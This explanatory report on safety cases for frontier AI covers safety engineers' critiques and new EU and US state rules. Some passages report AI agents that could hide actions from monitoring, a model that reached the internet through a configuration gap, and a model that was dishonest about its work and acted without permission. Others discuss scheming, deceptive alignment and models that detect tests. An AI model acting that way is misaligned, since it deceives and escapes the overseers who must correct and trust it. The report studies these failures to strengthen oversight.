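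METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found a more serious weakness in a pilot review earlier in 2026. Agents could have used one vulnerability to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. Such a vulnerability is worse for a control argument than a missed alert, because if agents can hide their actions, a log with no suspicious activity is no longer evidence that they behaved well.

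### Safety cases since September

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines. It described its security work, which included having teams of AI agents attack its own sandboxes, but does not appear to have published a safety case for the resumed runs.

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. It said that these and other new requirements were slowing its releases. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which performed worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, was sometimes dishonest with users about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had lost the evidence for a trustworthiness argument and did not release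 the model, but a safety case may not have caused that decision. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed it to the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

No complete OpenAI safety case seems to be public, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether these documents contain a real argument or mainly record the company's procedures. A few outside organisations will see more under agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have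 not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could be boxes in a GSN diagram, and they depend on one another. If the reasoning behind subversion is hard to detect, finding no attempts is weak evidence that there were none. Apollo would therefore do well to establish how good the monitoring is before drawing strong conclusions from internal records.

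Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement and the choice of assessors, but pointed out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

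The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to start this work, has not tried to make safety cases compulsory. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it acknowledged that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that practices for managing them have fallen behind. It offered to help developers establish good practice that could later become formal standards, but said it did not seek to mandate requirements.

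OpenAI wants the burden of proof to apply to its competitors too. On 30 November, it proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested tracking a model's progress partly by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text. One reason it gave for common standards was the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause. A developer that stops when its safety case fails loses ground to rivals that don't have to write one.

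## What safety engineers said of the borrowed methods

Before anyone had written a safety case for a frontier model, safety engineers were objecting to how AI researchers used their methods. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) complained that AI researchers and companies had adopted terms such as "safety" and "red teaming" but changed their meanings. She was a safety engineer at Trail of Bits, a software security firm, and had written a hazard analysis framework for code-writing models with OpenAI staff in 2022.

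### Words that changed meaning

AI researchers often treat a system as safe if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Engineers treat what people intend as a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt someone. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car that always does this may still force a lorry to brake hard. The engineers therefore add a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make anyone driving legally brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

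She concluded that a company cannot show a model is safe by showing that it behaves as intended. This holds for a chatbot that harms a third party while following its instructions. It is a weaker objection to researchers who worry that a model will pursue its own goals, because they consider misalignment itself a hazard, and alignment work reduces it. They would still need other safeguards, because a criminal can misuse a model that follows instructions perfectly.

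She also objected to using failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the parts of a machine and ask how each could fail and what would happen next. The method suits pumps and valves, which wear out at measurable rates. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and it does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions recur, so measuring random failures won't find the mistakes. Koessler and Schuett left most hardware techniques off the list they drew up later that year.

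"Red teaming" changed meaning more subtly. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI companies use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful output and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf thought "stress testing" would be more accurate. A company that has tested only its model does not know how its staff would cope with an attack. A security-style exercise before the Hugging Face breach might have warned OpenAI that it would be slow to react.

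She proposed giving each use of a general-purpose model an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which engineers intend a system to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying "vehicles" in general. She wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use, covering who would use the model, whom it would affect and which parts an attacker could reach.

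This would help most with accidents. A hospital can agree not to let a chatbot set drug doses, but a ransomware gang won't respect the limits in a developer's documents, and many frontier safety frameworks focus on that kind of misuse. Khlaaf also admitted that nobody could yet quantify the failures of machine-learning models as engineers do for older control systems. Many of the usual ways to build confidence in software don't work for these models either, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

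### Tests at release and decisions before it

The most detailed critique came from the University of York in March 2026. Feakins and colleagues examined safety case papers and company policies from AISI, GovAI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the papers on their list had been formally peer reviewed, which they attributed to how fast the field moves.

Safety engineers began with the reason AI researchers give for using safety cases, which is that industries such as nuclear power already use them. That precedent supports the idea only if AI developers also adopt the relevant techniques from those industries, not just the name and the diagrams.

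Safety engineers object mainly that developers start frontier AI safety cases too late. Engineers in older industries start a safety case while they are designing the system and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. In most frontier safety cases, the developer trains the model, tests it, and then argues that the tests found nothing bad enough to stop its release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, where engineers test what happens when a bird hits a propeller but also base their safety case on the choices they made throughout the design.

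If a system passes *n* independent tests, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in *n* cases. Demonstrating that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would therefore take about 3 billion hours of flying without one, or about 340,000 years. A developer who wanted equal confidence that a model would attack a network in fewer than one in a million tasks would need about 3 million realistic tests without an attack. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the general point that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence. In their tradition, the rest comes from understanding how the critical parts of a system work internally.

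Decisions early in development can also remove options later. For example, Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider the dangers of a new model architecture before building it. Some architectures may perform better but reason in a form people can't read. A company that adopts one can no longer monitor the model's written reasoning, and a safety case that starts at release can only document this loss because it comes too late to prevent it.

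The York researchers also disagreed with AISI about company culture. They read Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI (2025) as implying that arguments from an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They thought these arguments matter more as models become more capable and opaque, because safety then depends more on the people around the model.

Events later in 2026 support the York position on timing. The Hugging Face breach resulted from what models had learned in training, which no safety case for a public release would have covered. OpenAI's September guidelines on training runs addressed part of a critique made six months earlier.

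### One claim redrawn

The York researchers also found fault with how some safety cases connect claims to evidence. The cyber template by AISI and GovAI staff includes the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, and Feakins and colleagues point out that it goes straight from this claim to the evidence, without an argument linking them. As with the valve tests at the chlorine store, somebody still has to explain why a model that fails in laboratory tests would also fail against a real company. The wording of the claim is also a problem, because no amount of testing can show that there is no risk.

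The York paper contains an example in GSN that covers two dangers. One is a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, Feakins and colleagues claim that the developer has "sufficiently controlled" the danger, and they support the claim with separate arguments about development, deployment and the period after deployment. They did not redraw the cyber claim, but in the same form it might look like this:

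| Part of the argument | Cyber claim in the York form (invented) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | The developer has sufficiently controlled the risk that the model helps with a novel cyberattack, when customers use it through the company's website | The three goals below |
| Strategy | Argue about the controls at each stage of the model's life | None needed |
| Goal for development | Choices in training limited the model's ability to write working attacks | Comparison with an earlier model whose training data included more attack code |
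| Goal for deployment | Only verified security professionals can use its full hacking abilities | Records of identity checks, and outsiders' attempts to get past them |
| Goal after deployment | Monitoring detects attacks in time for staff to cut off the user | Share of planted attacks that the monitors caught, and how quickly staff responded |

In this version, the laboratory tests support only one branch of the claim instead of all of it. If the model turns out to be better at hacking than the tests suggested, the identity checks and monitoring may still protect people. The new wording also requires someone to state how much control is enough and for what use.

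But the York example doesn't answer that question either. Its lowest goals also rest directly on evidence. One is the claim that steps taken before training limit the model's ability to produce CBRN material, and the evidence is that filtering the data cut harmful outputs by "X%". A reviewer would need to know how large X has to be and why, but the diagram includes no argument for that. The York researchers meant the example as an illustration and left such figures blank on purpose, but it still has a gap much like the one they found in the AISI template.

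### Hazards and the risk that somebody accepts

Feakins and colleagues thought the hazard analysis behind these diagrams was inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues had limited their framework to catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues asked whether a known problem such as goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards the wrong objective, would then become a hazard only when someone expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage.

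Safety engineers list potential sources of harm as hazards first and judge their severity afterwards. A developer who lists only catastrophes is likely to leave out faults that look harmless at first. For example, a model that cheats on a coding exercise does almost no harm, but the same behavior is much more dangerous in a model that can use the internet.

The York researchers suggested that developers keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and what the developer is doing about it. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In their example, a model has learned about CBRN weapons from its training data, and the developer can't remove every relevant passage from so much text. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model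 to reason about written safety rules before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. Human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that risk as well.

This procedure would make published results more useful. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment had reduced scheming in their tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues treat the remaining scheming as a residual risk that the developer may be accepting. A rate of 0.9 per cent would still mean 9,000 cases in a million similar tasks, and the log would record who had accepted this.

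Their treatment of the worst disasters is less convincing. They acknowledge that if a model has even a negligible chance of wiping out humanity, the severity seems infinite, and they suggest ALARP as a way around this. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is grossly out of proportion to it, and the developer can never stop adding safeguards. ALARP works only after someone puts a finite value on the harm or sets a limit above which nobody may run the system.

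The York researchers saw a closer match in "safety integrity levels", which specify how reliably a safeguard has to work. Engineers work out the level they need from a risk assessment, usually with the help of an industry standard such as ISO 26262 for cars. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have numbered or named levels, but these start from what a model can do and aren't based on an industry standard. The York researchers wanted such a standard, although they noted that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

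### Where the system ends

A deeper disagreement concerns what a safety case should cover. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, and that AI companies define that system too narrowly, around the model. Robin Bloomfield works at City St George's in London and John Rushby at SRI International in California, and both first wrote about assuring AI in 1988. They presented the paper in November 2024 at a conference in Berkeley held by AISI, which had invited them and was among those they criticised.

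They describe the usual process for something like an autopilot in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the crew.
2. State what the autopilot must do, such as hold a given altitude.
3. Look for hazards, such as the nose suddenly pitching down.
4. Write safety requirements, including how rare a failure has to be.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard.
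6. Specify how the autopilot will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Write the assurance case that justifies putting it into service. (An assurance case is a safety case in a more general form.)

The safety engineers say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7. The accidents come from step 5 and the steps that feed into it, when engineers misjudge the surroundings or miss a hazard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 are an extreme example. Flight-control software pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings, a possibility the engineers had not dealt with properly. Most AI testing resembles step 7, since it checks how a finished model behaves. If AI follows the same pattern, its worst accidents will involve situations that nobody thought to test.

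Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a frontier developer can't simply follow the eight steps. The first five depend on knowing the application, and a general-purpose model has thousands. Steps 6 and 7 depend on knowing how the system works, and nobody understands a trained model well enough. They suggest working through all eight steps for each of a range of representative applications, including ordinary ones, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people use the same system.

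They also want "guards", simpler systems that watch the main one and step in when it leaves a safe range. A nuclear reactor's protection system does this with a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed picture of the core. The AI frameworks they examined relied on red teaming to find problems and on further training to fix them, which they compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) later argued more sharply, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, that attention tends to shift from the safe use of AI to "safe AI" as systems contain more of it, and that the opposite is needed.

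In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York (2025) propose combining four arguments in one safety case. ("BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.) The first weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and people's autonomy. The second covers the whole system in which the AI operates. The third covers models with a specific purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models. What frontier developers call a safety case would be only the fourth argument.

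One example of a BIG safety case covers software that recommends treatment for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors know that giving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, is dangerous when a patient's blood pressure is already high. Engineers can penalise the model during training for recommending this. The safety case cross-references the clinical and technical claims, so if doctors revise their view of the danger, engineers can see which part of the training is affected. The University of York also recommends the approach for systems built on frontier models.

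Habli and colleagues even say that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with a model's help also needs the intention, the materials and the equipment. This is true, but it should give developers little reassurance, because people with bad intentions exist and a developer can't choose who steals its model. Readers would also be wrong to conclude that the system argument is the customer's job. In July 2026, the system that did the damage consisted of OpenAI's models, tools and sandbox, and no customer had deployed it. Developers therefore also need a system argument for their own training and testing.

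Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made the most sweeping version of the complaint. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts. He objected that the report treated safety mainly as a technical problem, although system safety specialists have known for decades that software accidents also come from organisations, users and rules, and from how these interact with the technology. He welcomed the report's mention of system safety methods, but wanted researchers to include non-technical factors in the analysis from the beginning instead of adding them at the end. John McDermid, a co-author of the BIG paper, had contributed to the report that Dobbe criticised.

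Dobbe's proposal would change who does the work more than it would change the documents. A developer would need people who, like STPA analysts, study deadlines, staffing and authority as possible causes of an accident, and governments would have to help build up the discipline that trains them. That would take years, whereas a developer could put a guard on its network connection within a month.

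### How sure the authors are

Readers should also be able to judge from a safety case how far to trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident its assessors are. An assessor might be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, which means that one in twenty such claims would be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the confidence that current AI tests provide "very low".

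One method they describe is to assume the worst about how doubts combine. If a main claim depends on four others, each with a 5 per cent doubt, the doubts can add up to 20 per cent, so confidence in the main claim could be as low as 80 per cent. With twenty such claims, the doubts add up to 100 per cent and the method guarantees nothing. Even if the doubts are independent, the chance that all twenty claims are true is only 36 per cent. A long, detailed safety case can therefore be less trustworthy than a short one, although it looks more thorough.

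Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter form of assurance case, called Assurance 2.0, partly to stop people from convincing themselves. Reviewers write their doubts into the argument as "defeaters", such as "the model may have recognised the test". The people writing the case must refute each one or openly accept it as a residual risk. They may accept a step in the argument only when they can't think of any new information that would change their minds. Few claims about a frontier model would meet that standard, since new ways to draw out a model's abilities keep appearing.

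In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues (including Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to AI agents) tried the method on an argument that a frontier model could not help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to justify numbers for their confidence in the argument, but trying to do so improved it. They also had language models estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims through a Delphi procedure, so that others could repeat and inspect the process. A repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and when Murray and colleagues used language models as experts, the models' estimates were more certain than people's. The advice in Barrett's paper on which defeaters to investigate first is probably more useful to a developer than its percentages.

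### The profession's own doubts

Safety engineers also disagree about whether safety cases work in their own industries. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before, but had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open". The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the danger. The people who wrote and checked the existing one had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

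Habli and colleagues take the Nimrod as a warning about companies that adopt safety cases without the right attitude to safety. They consider that attitude the method's greatest strength. But relying on attitude makes the method, like the three lines model, hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failure on the wrong attitude. A method that works only for people who already take safety seriously also won't do much to restrain a careless AI company.

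Nancy Leveson, who created STPA, thought the problem lay partly in the task of arguing that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice mainly reassuring evidence, which later worried Clymer and colleagues too. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do when they look for hazards.

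Leveson and other critics have also pointed out that there is little evidence that safety cases work, which Buhl and colleagues acknowledged. Habli and colleagues report that industries adopted the method because it seemed reasonable. Britain's nuclear industry did so after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after 72 people died at Grenfell Tower in 2017. Such disasters also prompt other reforms, so the effect of the safety case is hard to isolate.

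This somewhat weakens the York critique of AI safety cases. It is alarming if AI developers have departed from a method that demonstrably saves lives, but if experienced people merely find the method sensible, the departure needs to be judged on its merits. Some of the York objections, such as the one about testing only finished models, are easily justified on their merits, while others rely more on precedent.

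Clymer and colleagues recommended "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. They are right about the history. Haddon-Cave's review proposed the new name, along with shorter documents that the operators would write themselves. But the objection doesn't show that a second document arguing against the safety case would do harm. Leveson's point about bias is a reason to want one, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "counter-cases" for much the same purpose. OpenAI's dissent report therefore has some support among safety engineers, though York would probably object to calling it a risk case.

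Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a similar worry from within AI safety. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he proposed that companies publish what they know about the risk instead of arguing that their systems are safe. He thought safety cases would make people at these companies reason worse.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old debate in their field about "paper safety", meaning documents that only confirm what a company had already decided. They say a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so it already does what he asks for. This answers him on what a good safety case contains, but does not address the incentive a company has to conclude "safe enough" when it must do so before it can sell a product. Anthropic's August 2026 report is called a risk report and is built around a structured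 argument, which suggests that risk reports and safety cases can be combined.

### What AI developers can say in reply

One reply is that the methods are new. The first papers on safety cases for frontier AI appeared in 2024, whereas nuclear engineers have had six decades to improve theirs. The York researchers were often comparing sketches, presented as incomplete, with the practice of mature industries. They acknowledged this, and called the AI work "immensely influential" and valuable for thinking about deployment. But newness is a better excuse for a research paper than for a company that is releasing products, especially when the missing step is a long-established one such as listing hazards.

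Developers can also object that they lack data on failures. An engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but the parts of a neural network don't fail separately. The safety engineers concede most of this. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. They expect the same of formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. They also point out that other industries take many of their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

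The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A valve can't detect whether it is in a workshop or a chemical plant. Volkswagen's cars did detect emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could find the code. A model might learn to detect tests and change its behaviour without anyone intending it. If it recognised every test, the rule about 3 in *n* would no longer apply, because even 3 million clean tests would be little evidence of how it behaves outside them.

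This problem is a reason to go beyond tests of the finished model, as the York researchers recommend. Training records can show whether a company rewarded the model for cheating, which a clean test result can't. The deceptive alignment branch of Feakins and colleagues' diagram also includes evidence about how often the model was aware of being tested. That evidence comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, because people can't reliably predict what a model will learn from its training, and interpretability is a young science.

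Guards depend less on interpreting the model correctly. A filter that blocks every internet connection works equally well on an honest model and a deceptive one, as long as the model can't find a way around it. Control arguments rest on the same idea. Engineers could help most with closing off ways around the filter, because a capable model will look for any gap a tired engineer left. In September 2026, a configuration error left the gap that let OpenAI's model onto the internet.

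## Borrowed methods in law and company rules, from 2025

AI developers can ignore safety engineers' advice unless a law or their own commitments require them to follow it. Since 2025, several laws and company policies have created duties that resemble the borrowed methods. The resemblance does not prove that lawmakers took the methods from the research, because some were already common in banking and workplace safety, and statutes rarely cite their sources. Better evidence is that the same people worked on both the research and the rules, or that a document names its influences.

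### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025). The Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose chapter on safety and security contains the closest matches to the borrowed methods. The Code's chairs, independent experts appointed by the Commission, describe it as voluntary in *AI Act Documents* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act). Companies can comply with the Act in other ways, and Meta must do so because it declined to sign the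 Code in 2025.

A signatory must write a safety framework, follow it, and assess at least once a year whether it is adequate and whether staff have kept to it. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy of the framework. This is management-based regulation because the company writes its own plan, which the regulator then reads.

The Code sets specific rules for reporting but only a broad standard for safeguards, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues had recommended in a 2024 paper. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and ten days to report a death, but its safeguards only have to be "appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was a vice-chair of Working Group 4, which covered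 governance. His role is a documented link between the research and the Code, but it does not show who drafted which clause.

For each systemic risk, the Code normally requires signatories to define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. They may also include risk estimates in the definition. Requiring capability thresholds while leaving risk thresholds optional is close to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in 2024. Signatories must also estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be as loose as "moderate".

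The Code requires a safety margin to allow for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer's next cyber tier begins when a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and outside testers have usually got 15 percentage points more out of its models than its own staff did. It should then treat a model that scores 45 per cent in its own tests as having reached the tier. (The numbers are invented. The Code sets neither the tier nor the margin.)

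Under the Code, the developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria for "acceptable" itself and justifies them to the AI Office. Campos and colleagues at SaferAI had wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of risk. The Code here follows the companies' existing practice.

Before a model goes on sale, the signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include the test results, an explanation of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These are the claim, argument, context and evidence of a safety case, although the commitment on Model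 Reports does not use the term. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. This resembles the first stage Buhl and colleagues suggested for safety cases, except that the Commission can later order a recall.

The three lines model appears in the Code almost complete, under other names.

| Role in the Code | Who can hold it | Counterpart in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
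| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who runs neither research nor products, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent | Third line |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board |

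The match is too close to be accidental. But the three lines model is standard in corporate governance, so the drafters could have taken it from there without reading Schuett's paper on AI companies. Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues do name RAND's research report on securing model weights as guidance a developer might follow.

The arrangement in the table is also optional. A company that adopts it is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly, and one that doesn't has to justify its alternative. The list of levels to which a company assigns responsibility includes internal audit only "if available". Schuett had found no frontier developer with an internal audit function, and the Code makes setting one up the easiest way to comply but does not require it.

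### A plan in California and an audit in Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, so it too is management-based regulation. The framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practices.

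SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. HSE's limit for industrial sites uses a similar but unrelated number of deaths, and also sets a frequency. SB 53 specifies which disasters developers must plan for but not how unlikely those disasters have to be, so its definition is not a risk threshold.

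An earlier draft of SB 53 also required a yearly audit of whether the developer was following its own plan, but legislators removed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). Illinois included the requirement in its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. That law is modelled largely on the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

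The auditor tests compliance with the Illinois law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit report has to describe and explain any material departures from those requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, and what they looked at. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

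The Illinois audit is mainly a governance audit, in the terms that Gomez and colleagues used for internal audit. It should catch a skipped test, but it could pass a developer that ran a very easy one, if that was the test its framework described. Someone would have to judge the framework itself as well as whether the developer followed it, and the Illinois audit does not clearly assign that job to anyone.

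The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing. Accountants have had decades to agree on how to audit a balance sheet, but there is no such agreement yet on capability tests. The first auditors will have to work out what the phrase requires for these tests, and the developers that pay them will have an interest in what they decide.

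The penalties are small for companies this size. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Developers will probably care more about the published summary, or about a court reading the full report after an accident.

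The known influences on the audit clause are political. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report from Rewind 93.5, later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency managers raised concerns. Research on AI audits may have influenced the amendments through any of these parties, but the only evidence is that the clause resembles the research.

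### What survived of regulatory markets

California's SB 813 drew on the idea of regulatory markets, in which the government sets the required result and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it. The bill's first AI version, in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each organization would have presented a plan for keeping risk acceptable. It would also have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short.

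Developers would have had a strong reason to get a certificate. In the version shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer sued for injury or property damage could have used the certificate as a defence. The next version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Either version would have carried the same danger as the credit rating agencies, while also giving developers protection in court.

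Legislators then replaced the certifiers' powers with a state commission that would write standards, and finally dropped the commission too. The governor signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations".

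| Part of a regulatory market | First AI version (2025) | Enacted law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The government sets the result | Partly: the state would judge each certifier's plan for keeping risk acceptable | No |
| Private regulators need state approval | Yes, for three years at a time | Yes |
| Developers must hire one | No, but a certificate would protect them in court | No, and an audit is just one piece of evidence in court |
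| The private regulator imposes requirements on its clients | Yes, and it could withdraw a certificate | No |
| The state can withdraw its approval | It could decline to renew | Yes |

Private experts are still approved and can still lose that approval. But there isn't much of a market for verifiers, because there is no required result, no duty to hire one and no reward for doing so. Under GovBuddy's text, nobody has to engage a verifier to develop or run an AI system. If a harmed person sues, an audit that followed the state's criteria is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

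California's grounds for withdrawing approval suit frontier AI better than Hadfield and Clark's original test, which was the clients' record of harm. When disasters are rare, that record takes too long to show anything. California's agency has to consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and departures from proper standards. It can check for all of these before anybody gets hurt, but it will need staff who can recognise them.

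The law lets a verifier take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result. This condition does not stop a developer from switching to a more lenient verifier the next year.

Its companion, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, they must register with the state before selling audits of compliance with California law, and they may not audit a company in which they have an interest that could impair their independence, or seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. The law borrows explicitly from finance. It exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions, and sends complaints about them to the state's accountancy board.

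As of July 2026, California had not enacted a requirement for AI audits, although legislators had tried at least six times. Business groups had told them that an AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed standards or discipline. California decided to build the profession first by registering auditors, while Illinois enacted an audit requirement and allowed until 2028 to prepare for it.

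*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, links SB 813 to one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI. The bill's link to regulatory markets is weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Fathom, an advocacy group, as the bill's sponsor and quotes a supporter, Omidyar Network, as saying that the state would set the outcomes and accredited experts would verify them. That summarizes Hadfield and Clark's idea, but the committee's account of the bill's background does not mention them.

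Their idea may have more success in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, a federal centre would license verification organisations, and large developers would have to retain one twice a year. Verifiers would also judge whether a developer's framework is adequate; it is unclear whether the Illinois audit covers this.

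### What developers wrote for themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it must have under the EU Code. OpenAI says the approach is "informed by" ISO 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that it draws on METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies.

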